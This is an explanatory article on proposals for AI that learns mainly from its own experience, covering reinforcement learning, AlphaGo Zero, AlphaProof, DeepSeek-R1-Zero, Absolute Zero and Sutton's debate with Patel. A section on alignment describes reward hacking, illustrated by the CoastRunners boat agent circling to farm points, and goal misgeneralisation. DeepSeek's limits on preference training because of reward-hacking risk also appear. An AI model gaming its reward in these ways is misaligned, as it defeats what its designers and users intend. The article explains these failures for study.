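# AI that learns mainly from its own experience: the proposals and their risks

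## What does it mean for an AI to learn from experience?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and changes its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. The data it produces by doing this are its experience. Today's best-known AI systems began instead by learning to predict an enormous body of text written by people. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that the next generation of AI will gain superhuman abilities mainly from experience, with human data in a much smaller role. Silver led the work at the AI company DeepMind on AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Critics think that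 human data does more than teach skills, and that an AI that learns without it may be harder to keep safe.

### Two ways to learn Go

Go is a convenient example because researchers have trained programs to play it both ways. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

One way to build a Go program is to train it to imitate strong players. The programmers collect records of these players' games and show the positions to a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. They adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the move the expert chose. With enough records, the network predicts expert moves well, even in positions that weren't in its training data. But the procedure doesn't measure whether a move is good, so if strong players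 share a mistaken habit, the network learns it too.

The other way is for the program to learn by playing against itself. It starts with random moves, plays many games, and adjusts its weights so that moves that lead to wins become more likely. Nobody shows it good moves, so it has to find them itself, which means sometimes trying moves it currently rates poorly. Researchers call this exploration, and deciding how much to explore is a problem that doesn't arise when a program learns by copying.

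Learning by playing has its own vocabulary, which the Go program illustrates.

| Term | Meaning | In Go |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The system that acts and learns | The program |
| Action | What the agent does at one step | Placing a stone |
| Observation | What the agent receives from its environment | The board after the opponent's reply |
| Reward | The number the agent learns to increase | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
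| Policy | The agent's way of choosing actions | A probability for each legal move |
| Value function | A learned estimate of the reward to come from a given situation onwards | The chance of winning from this position |
| World model | A prediction of what will happen if the agent takes a given action | What the board will look like after a move |

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Sacrificing a stone in Go earns no reward, but it may raise the value of the position by making a later win more likely. Go differs most from ordinary life in its world model, because the rules determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. An agent that gives health advice has no such rules for how its user's body will respond, so it would have to learn its world model from what it observes.

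### Learning before the game ends

A game of Go can run past two hundred moves, and the agent receives a reward only at the end. If it loses, it is hard to tell which move was responsible. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton developed, addresses this problem by using changes in the agent's own predictions as a learning signal.

Suppose the value function puts the chance of winning at 0.5. The agent plays a move, the opponent answers, and the value function puts the new position at 0.6. The game is still undecided, but the prediction has risen by 0.1, and the agent can use that difference at once to make the move more likely next time. The same difference also corrects the earlier estimate, which now looks a little low:

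new estimate = 0.5 + α × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.51, with α = 0.1

The step size α sets how much a single surprise changes the estimate. If the prediction had fallen to 0.4, the agent would have made the move less likely and lowered the earlier estimate to 0.49. For tasks that also give rewards along the way, the general form of the difference is r + γV(next) − V(now), where V is the value function, r is the reward just received, and γ is a factor, usually slightly below 1, that discounts later rewards.

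At the start of training these estimates are unreliable, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is no evidence that the agent's position has improved. After the last move, the agent uses the actual result, 1 or 0, in place of the next estimate. It therefore learns to judge positions near the end of the game first, and over many games its estimates become accurate for progressively earlier positions.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton used chess to explain the idea. Capturing a piece raises the expected chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks the same mechanism would work for an agent with a ten-year goal, such as building a company. But building a company is very different from playing a board game, where the agent can play millions of rounds and the result is clear.

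### From backgammon to AlphaZero

The first striking success of TD learning came in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that began with random weights and learned by playing itself. In one experiment, it received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games. The later versions that made TD-Gammon famous were much stronger, and one of them lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. But those versions also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand to capture expert concepts, so their strength came partly from human knowledge.

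Two decades later, AlphaGo relied more on people. Its policy first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* in 2017, set out how it learned. For any position the network produces move probabilities **p** and a predicted result v. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the rules to work out the boards and the network to judge them. This search yields a better set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the weights to reduce

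(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the network's quick judgement towards the choices that the slower search reached. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The value estimate here learns from final results and does without the TD step, so TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero share the self-play and differ in the update.

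After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Learning without human data explains only part of that margin, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues attributed roughly 600 Elo points to each of two changes in the network's design. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

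Two of their other comparisons better isolate the effect of the human data. In the first, they trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves, and it chose the expert's move 60.4% of the time. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player beat it within its first day of training, despite being worse at predicting human moves. In the second, they tested AlphaGo Master, which shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but had started from human games and kept some hand-made features. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

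AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but its designers gave it the exact rules, the list of legal moves and a scoring procedure, which together amount to a perfect simulator with an unambiguous reward. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and other games, and according to Silver and Sutton it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that methods built on human knowledge help in the short term and then stall, while general methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake them. He drew this lesson from seventy years of such episodes in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay has been very influential, though it generalises from a handful of fields. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one period and need not hold for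 the next seventy years.

### How a language model is made

The success in games did not carry over to open-ended work. Silver and Sutton attribute this to the gap between closed problems, which have one precisely defined reward, and the real world, which has many rewards that seem ill-defined. There is no simulator or final score for running a hospital ward or writing a contract. But human text contains examples of almost every task people do, so researchers turned to it.

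In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. This resembles the copying method in Go, with written language in place of the game records. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it what form an answer should take.

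Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The language model then becomes the agent: its observation is the prompt, its action is the response, and its reward is the reward model's score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so that training maximises

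score − β × (distance from the earlier model)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward is a forecast of what a person would prefer on reading the answer. Whether the advice would have worked does not enter into it.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes code that must pass a set of tests, and the reward depends on the result. This is the stage of language-model training most similar to self-play in Go, and systems such as AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero rely on it heavily. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, projects aimed at reasoning and agent work often skip the preference stage.

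The guide also notes that reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts a model already makes, a limit that matters for the dispute over human data. A random Go player wins half its games against another random player, so there is always something to reinforce. But random text almost never contains a correct proof, so a model needs pretraining on human text to become good enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

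The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of scientists, found that capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Sutton leaves partly open whether language models confirm his lesson or will be overtaken as it predicts. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them.

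### When the reward and the intention differ

An agent that learns by trial and error learns to do whatever its reward function rewards. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and reinforcement learning can fail at this even when training appears to go well.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

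This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) traced the failure to the points for hitting targets, which were meant to guide the agent to the finish. Such extra rewards can change which behaviour is best overall unless, roughly speaking, each one equals the change in some score assigned to the boat's situation. A boat that circled back to where it started would then gain nothing overall from these rewards.

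Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. Suppose the designers had rewarded only finishing, and every training course ended at the right-hand edge of the map. The agent might learn to steer right. It would earn full reward in training, but on a course that ended on the left it would steer skilfully away from the finish. Correcting the reward function would not help, because it already rewarded the right thing.

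One remedy OpenAI suggested for the boat was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would have tried to finish it too.

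## What do Silver and Sutton propose, and why?

An agent that imitated human players would have finished the boat race, but probably wouldn't have raced much better than those players. Silver and Sutton think AI as a whole is now in a similar position. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, their chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, makes an argument about the direction of the field and reports no new experiments. They favour experience because, unlike a fixed body of text, it can keep improving as the agents do.

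### Three periods of AI

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI by what its leading systems learned from. In the era of simulation, systems such as TD-Gammon and AlphaZero learned in simulators. Other agents trained this way equalled or beat people at poker and the video game StarCraft II, and the same methods worked on a few practical tasks such as cooling data centres. These agents could find strategies that nobody had shown them, but only in closed problems.

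The era of human data produced AI with a wider range of abilities. A single language model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, none of which AlphaZero could do. Silver and Sutton think that in gaining this range, agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Several standard parts of reinforcement learning also fell out of use. Human raters replaced the value function, human text gave models a good enough start that they needed to explore less, and reasoning in human language reduced the need for a world model.

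In the era of experience, AI would combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries. Silver and Sutton believe this era may already have started, and their main example is AlphaProof. It first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

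AlphaProof generated a thousand proofs for each human one, which fits the prediction that experience will dwarf human data. This is weaker evidence about the open-ended world, because a proof checker's result is as clear as the result of a game of Go. AlphaProof also needed the human proofs to start learning. Silver and Sutton's periods are only a rough guide to the history. They call their chart of the periods a sketch, and they place AlphaGo in the era of simulation although it first learned from human games.

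### How the new agents would differ

Most conversations with a language model are short, and little or nothing carries over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to keep learning from one long stream of actions and observations that lasts months or years. Their example is a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices, which would follow sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjust its advice to the trends. Such an agent could also recommend things whose benefits come late, such as a hard exercise programme that may leave the user sore for weeks. An agent that aims only to give a satisfactory answer today has no reason to suggest such a programme.

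Sutton connected this, in his interview with Patel, with the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning how a particular company works and what a particular client likes. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he even objected to the term "continual learning" (learning that continues while a system is in use), because he thinks all learning is continual.

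Sutton told Patel that with current methods, learning something new often damages what a neural network learned before, and that researchers have few automated ways to make learning in one situation carry over well to another. The joint paper is more optimistic, describing today's technology as already a powerful enough foundation, given suitably chosen algorithms.

The next feature is a wider range of actions and observations. A chatbot receives and produces text, whereas an animal communicates with the same senses and muscles it uses for everything else. Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate computers, either through the screens and menus that people use or by running code, and to use those computers to act on the physical world. A scientific agent might monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton saw this change under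 way in 2025. Language models had first learned to use software tools mainly from human examples, and later improved by running code and observing what happened.

Silver and Sutton also want grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences in the environment. In RLHF, people judge a response before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement.

| Goal | Human prejudgement | Grounded reward |
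|---|---|---|
| Better health | An expert rates the agent's advice | Resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity |
| Learning a language | An expert rates the teaching | Exam results |
| Less global warming | An expert rates a proposed experiment | Measured carbon dioxide levels |
| A stronger material | An expert rates a proposed experiment | Tensile strength in a materials simulator |

Grounded rewards can still come from people. If a user eats a cake made from the agent's recipe and reports that it was tasty, the report measures a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert's opinion of the recipe does not. So the proposal would keep human feedback but collect it after the agent's advice has been tried.

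The examples raise practical problems. Atmospheric carbon dioxide depends on what everyone on Earth does, so one agent's effect on it would be nearly impossible to detect. The strength of a simulated material is only as reliable as the simulator. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents from their use in real digital workspaces, identifies a more general problem, which is that open-ended settings provide no automatic way to tell whether a change the agent caused met the task's true objective. The agent can gather any amount of experience and still have no signal for whether it did well. Silver and Sutton's answer is to let user feedback adjust the reward function, which raises its own difficulties.

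The last feature they propose is planning and reasoning in terms not taken from human thought. Many language models now write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Silver and Sutton accept that a model can in principle carry out any computation this way, but they think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium. They expect agents to find more efficient ones by trial and error.

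They also want the agent to reason by making predictions it can check. Suppose the health agent is deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model would predict how each recommendation would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. The agent would choose the recommendation with the better predicted outcome, observe the result and correct the model where it was wrong. Language models do not normally work like this, but Silver and Sutton suggest combining this kind of prediction with language-model reasoning. They acknowledge that less human-like reasoning may be harder for people to interpret.

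### Do human data set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton make both a cautious and a stronger case against human data, and the cautious one is easier to defend. Early in the paper, they write that imitation alone "likely cannot" achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Later, they say flatly that agents trained with human-centred methods cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton think that useful human data are running out. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, developers have used most of the sources that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. They add that progress from supervised learning on human data, which means training a system to reproduce the answers people gave, is "demonstrably slowing". They offer no measurements for either claim. Even if both are right, a language model that also learns from checked answers could keep improving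 quickly, because the slowdown concerns progress from human data alone. Scarcity gives developers a reason to find an additional source of data, but it does not make the human data they already have less useful.

A model can also train on text it writes itself, but Silver and Sutton expect any fixed procedure for producing such text to fall behind as the model gets stronger. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the agent. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which relates AI to theories of cognition based on interaction, takes their central argument to be that data must improve with the agent and that only the agent's own experience can do that. In Go, the data improves almost automatically. In other domains, an agent has to keep finding tasks at the limit of its ability, and acting more does not guarantee that it will find them.

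Silver and Sutton also point out that new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from existing data. But a new theorem can follow from old ones, so a system that learned the old ones from people may still be able to find it, as human mathematicians do.

The argument about raters is stronger. If a person's judgement determines the reward, a good idea that the person fails to appreciate gets no reward. A Go teacher grading AlphaZero move by move might well have marked down the strategies that later changed how people play. Rewarding the result of the game reinforces those strategies whether or not anyone understands them. So a clear outcome, where one is available, is a better guide to superhuman play than a person's judgement.

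But the ceiling may be higher than this suggests. A rater limits an agent to answers that people can recognise as good, and these may be far better than any they could find themselves. Checking a proof, for example, is usually much easier than discovering one. The argument also assumes that the outcome measures the right thing. When it doesn't, a rater may be right to disapprove, as with the boat that circled in the lagoon.

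Silver and Sutton argue that an AI that only imitates today's experts would inherit their mistakes and become an "echo chamber". They illustrate this with a thought experiment. An AI trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits. One from 1,000 years ago might have used God, one from 300 years ago Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles.

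This is a good argument that an AI needs contact with the world to correct errors that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't show that the AI should learn less from people. Newton and the founders of quantum mechanics had studied the physics they went on to replace, and they relied on measurements that other people had recorded. The argument is compatible with an AI that learns from human text first and experiments afterwards, or one that proposes experiments for people to carry out. The last example in the series, quantum mechanics, also fits poorly, because physicists have not discarded it as a fallacy.

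### Could one reward be enough?

If agents stop imitating people, something else has to give them the wide range of abilities that language models get from human text. Silver and Sutton draw here on a hypothesis from an earlier paper they co-wrote with others. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

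Their main example is a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where it stored them. No one needs to set perception, memory and social intelligence as separate goals, because each helps the squirrel eat.

Silver and colleagues claim that one simple reward in a sufficiently complex environment would call for most or all of these abilities. This is much stronger than the trivial claim that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by inventing a reward for it, for instance by rewarding an agent whenever it writes a grammatical sentence. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying technology and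 found a pebble-collecting company. On this view, almost any reward could lead to general intelligence. The hypothesis is about what an agent would be able to do, so even if it is true, the agent's goal might not be one people want.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents could reach this point by learning through trial and error. They cite AlphaZero, which learned openings, endgames and the balance of attack and defence from wins and losses alone. They acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. That is a large gap, because an ability can be useful for earning a reward and still be so hard to find by chance that the agent never acquires it.

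They also reject learning from a fixed body of data, however large. They write that records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. The 2025 paper's argument about discoveries beyond human data is a later version of this point.

Some critics find the hypothesis too loose to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its defenders repeat that reward is enough without offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness seems fair for the general hypothesis, since one can describe nearly any successful behaviour afterwards as serving some reward. The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test, because researchers can build such agents and see which abilities appear.

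In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that the reward in the hypothesis is a scalar, a single number, while people and animals pursue several goals that conflict. Silver and colleagues had said that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting rules out some reasonable choices. For example, a health assistant might have three possible plans, each scored out of 10 for fitness and for sleep.

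| Plan | Fitness | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If fitness has weight w and sleep has weight 1 − w, the plans score

A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

For any w, either A or B scores at least 5. No weighting selects C, although it is the only plan that ruins neither the user's sleep nor their fitness, and many people would prefer it.

A weighted sum cannot rank C first, but a single-number reward can be calculated in other ways. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, C would get 4 and the others 0. The 2025 paper allows for this, because it suggests computing the reward with a neural network, which could learn such a rule. A strict priority is harder to represent. For example, a user might accept no extra risk of injury for any gain in fitness, and consider fitness only when choosing between equally safe plans. When risk and fitness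 can both vary continuously, no single number reproduces that ordering exactly, though a very heavy penalty on risk may come close enough in practice.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them at once, and so adapt almost immediately when the user's priorities change, while an agent that has only received the combined number has to learn again. This matters for the 2025 proposal because user feedback would keep changing the reward function.

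In 2025, Silver and Sutton repeat that one grounded reward signal might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence. But they do not rely on a single fixed reward, and they add that pursuing one would not give users a general-purpose assistant they could direct towards their own goals.

### Sutton's case against language models

In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton treat language models as systems that can take part in the era of experience. Sutton took a more radical position in his September 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that predicting human text is the wrong foundation. Patel disputed nearly every step of his argument.

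Patel began with the common view that a network must build a world model to predict trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that people have a world model, and that copying what they say is not the same as having one. He said a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. Patel pointed out that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said a different reply would not surprise it, in the sense that nothing in the model would change. Patel then suggested that next-token prediction is this kind of learning from surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to one.

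Sutton is largely right about a model whose weights stay fixed after release, but he is less convincing about training. Laboratory reports describe a method and then a result, and written dialogues include the other person's reply, so a network that predicts such text is often predicting what happened next, as people recorded it. But the text doesn't show what follows from the network's own actions.

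Researchers can add that missing information without abandoning language models. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a method between imitation learning and reinforcement learning. A language agent learns from human demonstrations, but it also tries its own actions and learns from the states that result, even where the environment provides no reward.

Patel offered another example of adaptation, a model that abandons a failing approach partway through a mathematics problem and starts again, but Sutton was not persuaded. In their joint paper, however, Silver and Sutton count adaptation within a model's context as learning from experience, even if the model's weights do not change, provided that it responds to feedback from the environment. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else would qualify. It is less clear that Patel's example would,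 because nothing outside the model has responded.

Sutton's deeper complaint is that language models have no goal. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that the models' goal is next-token prediction, but Sutton disagreed because predicting a token does not change the world. Patel then argued that the models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to pure computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

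After that concession, the charge that language models lack goals applies mainly to pretraining. Once developers train a model to obtain a reward, it has a goal in Sutton's sense. It is still an open question how well such training works in fields where a program can't check the answer.

They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel said that children begin by imitating, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to follow, and that psychologists recognise no basic animal learning process called imitation. He had also used infants as an example in an earlier talk, showing a video of one exploring its toys, according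 to NUS News in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). *Reward is enough*, which Silver wrote with Sutton and others, is more favourable to imitation. It calls imitation an important ability in humans and animals that may speed up the learning of language and motor skills, though it treats learning by observation as much broader than copying recorded actions.

Patel argued that human text is still a good place to start, since it lets some of a model's early attempts succeed. Sutton answered that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and that text prediction provides no truth to have beliefs about. When a model says something, no feedback shows what it should have said. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so an agent can test what people have told it. But by the same reasoning, knowledge from text becomes testable once developers add a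 reward, as Patel proposed.

Patel added that defenders of language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and differ from Sutton only over the starting point. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said it had turned out badly in practice in every case behind *The Bitter Lesson*. He speculated that the reason might be psychological, in that researchers become locked into the approach they began with.

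## How far can an AI do without human data?

People can contribute to an AI's training by writing the text it starts from, showing it how to do a task, choosing the problems it practises on or judging its answers. AlphaGo Zero needed almost none of this, but the systems that have taken its approach into mathematics and programming each kept some of it. Learning "beyond human data" is therefore a matter of degree. The degree also matters for safety, because a worry about an agent that has never learned from people may not apply to one that started by learning from a huge amount of their writing.

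The systems in this table run roughly from the most human input to the least.

| System | Starting point | Human examples of the task | Source of the problems | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with RLHF | Human text | Example answers | People | A model of people's rankings |
| AlphaProof | Human text and code | Steps from human proofs | People, through machine translation | A proof checker |
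| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Human text | None after pretraining | People | Known answers and tests |
| Absolute Zero | Human text and code | None after pretraining | The model itself | Running the code |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | None | The rules of Go | The rules of Go |

### Without human raters

AlphaProof needs no human raters because it writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one step. Each tactic takes one point off the score, so shorter proofs score higher. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network suggests moves and estimates the value of the position, while a search looks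 ahead.

The checker can reject bad proofs but can't train a network to write good ones, so AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Hubert and colleagues call this an essential foundation for the later stages. The network then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics.

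AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, because mathematics has no single starting position, like Go's empty board, from which an agent could reach everything else. The team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a language model to translate them into Lean, producing several versions of each, for a total of about 80 million. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model's first attempt at translation was correct for only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems. These mistakes did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements.

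From then on, AlphaProof learned mainly from its own successes. It discarded failed attempts and added each completed proof or disproof to its training data. Throughout this phase, 10% of the steps in each training batch still came from the human proofs in Mathlib, and the other 90% came from AlphaProof's own work.

Silver and Sutton's count of a thousand machine proofs for each human one leaves out the 300 billion tokens of text and the million problems that people wrote. Translating those problems took the equivalent of about 100,000 days on one of Google's AI chips, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then spent learning to prove them.

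At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. The two it failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

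AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of its three solutions, training on variants of the problem until it could prove the original. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of these variants, some simpler and some more general. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with a long search alone, and 58.3% with this extra training and about a thousand times as much computation. This is good evidence that an agent can keep improving through practice on a problem that nobody has shown it how to solve. However, the practice problems came from a language model that had learned from human text.

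### Without worked solutions

AlphaProof learned from human proofs what a step should look like. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried leaving such examples out because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model explores. It described the result in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

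The company took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and went straight to reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first. A program then gave a reward for a correct result and for following the required format. The amount by which training reinforces an answer, called its advantage, depends on how its reward r compares with the other answers to the same question:

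advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to reason in the ways that led to the correct answers. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

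The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's answers grew longer during training without any instruction to reason at length, and it began to check its work and try alternatives.

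This is a large gain from rewards alone. But the pretrained model could already solve about one in six AIME problems, and human text contains many examples of people checking their own work. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model when to use habits it had already picked up, so the scores don't show how much of the reasoning was new. People also wrote the questions and supplied the correct answers.

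R1-Zero was much weaker at writing and general questions, and its reasoning was hard to read. To turn it into a more useful product, the company put back much of what it had removed when it built DeepSeek-R1. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of tasks, and added learned rewards for being helpful and harmless. The helpfulness reward was trained on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model, so a system trained on human text partly replaced the human raters. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. This suggests that removing human examples works best where a program can check the answer, and that elsewhere developers still rely on people or on models trained to resemble them.

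### Without human problems

R1-Zero still depended on people for its questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own. The model proposes programming puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle is built around a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

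The difficulty is to make the model propose puzzles that are worth solving. Zhao and colleagues have it attempt each new puzzle several times and reward the proposal according to its success rate s:

proposal reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A puzzle that the model solves in one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves in seven out of eight gets 0.125. Puzzles that it always or never solves get nothing. The reward is highest for puzzles that the model can only just solve, and these get harder as the model improves, just as an improving opponent gets harder to beat in self-play.

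Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. A model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, improved its average score across standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-chosen problems, averaged 48.6. In mathematics alone, however, the self-taught model averaged 39.1, below the 45.8 of the strongest model trained on human mathematics problems.

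Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using no external data. This is true of the second stage of training, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model they started with.

| Pretrained model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
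| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The Llama model, which started out by far the weakest, gained the least. Pretraining on code also helped with mathematics. The 7-billion-weight coding model started 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. So the model could learn without human-written problems partly because it had already learned a lot from human code. People had also chosen the three kinds of puzzle and built the programming language used to mark the answers.

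### Without human text

Agents that start with no human text have been limited to settings with exact rules and a clear score, though some of these settings are useful. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the search for a better way to sort data into a single-player game. Their agent found previously unknown routines in an area of computing that experts had worked on for decades.

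One experiment shows why such an agent can find strategies that people miss. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, players moved through a network of links that gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Only one of 600 people discovered it, and four others then learned it. Players took paths with several losses less often than they would have by choosing at random. A reinforcement learning agent explored 1,000 such networks and found the strategy in under five minutes.

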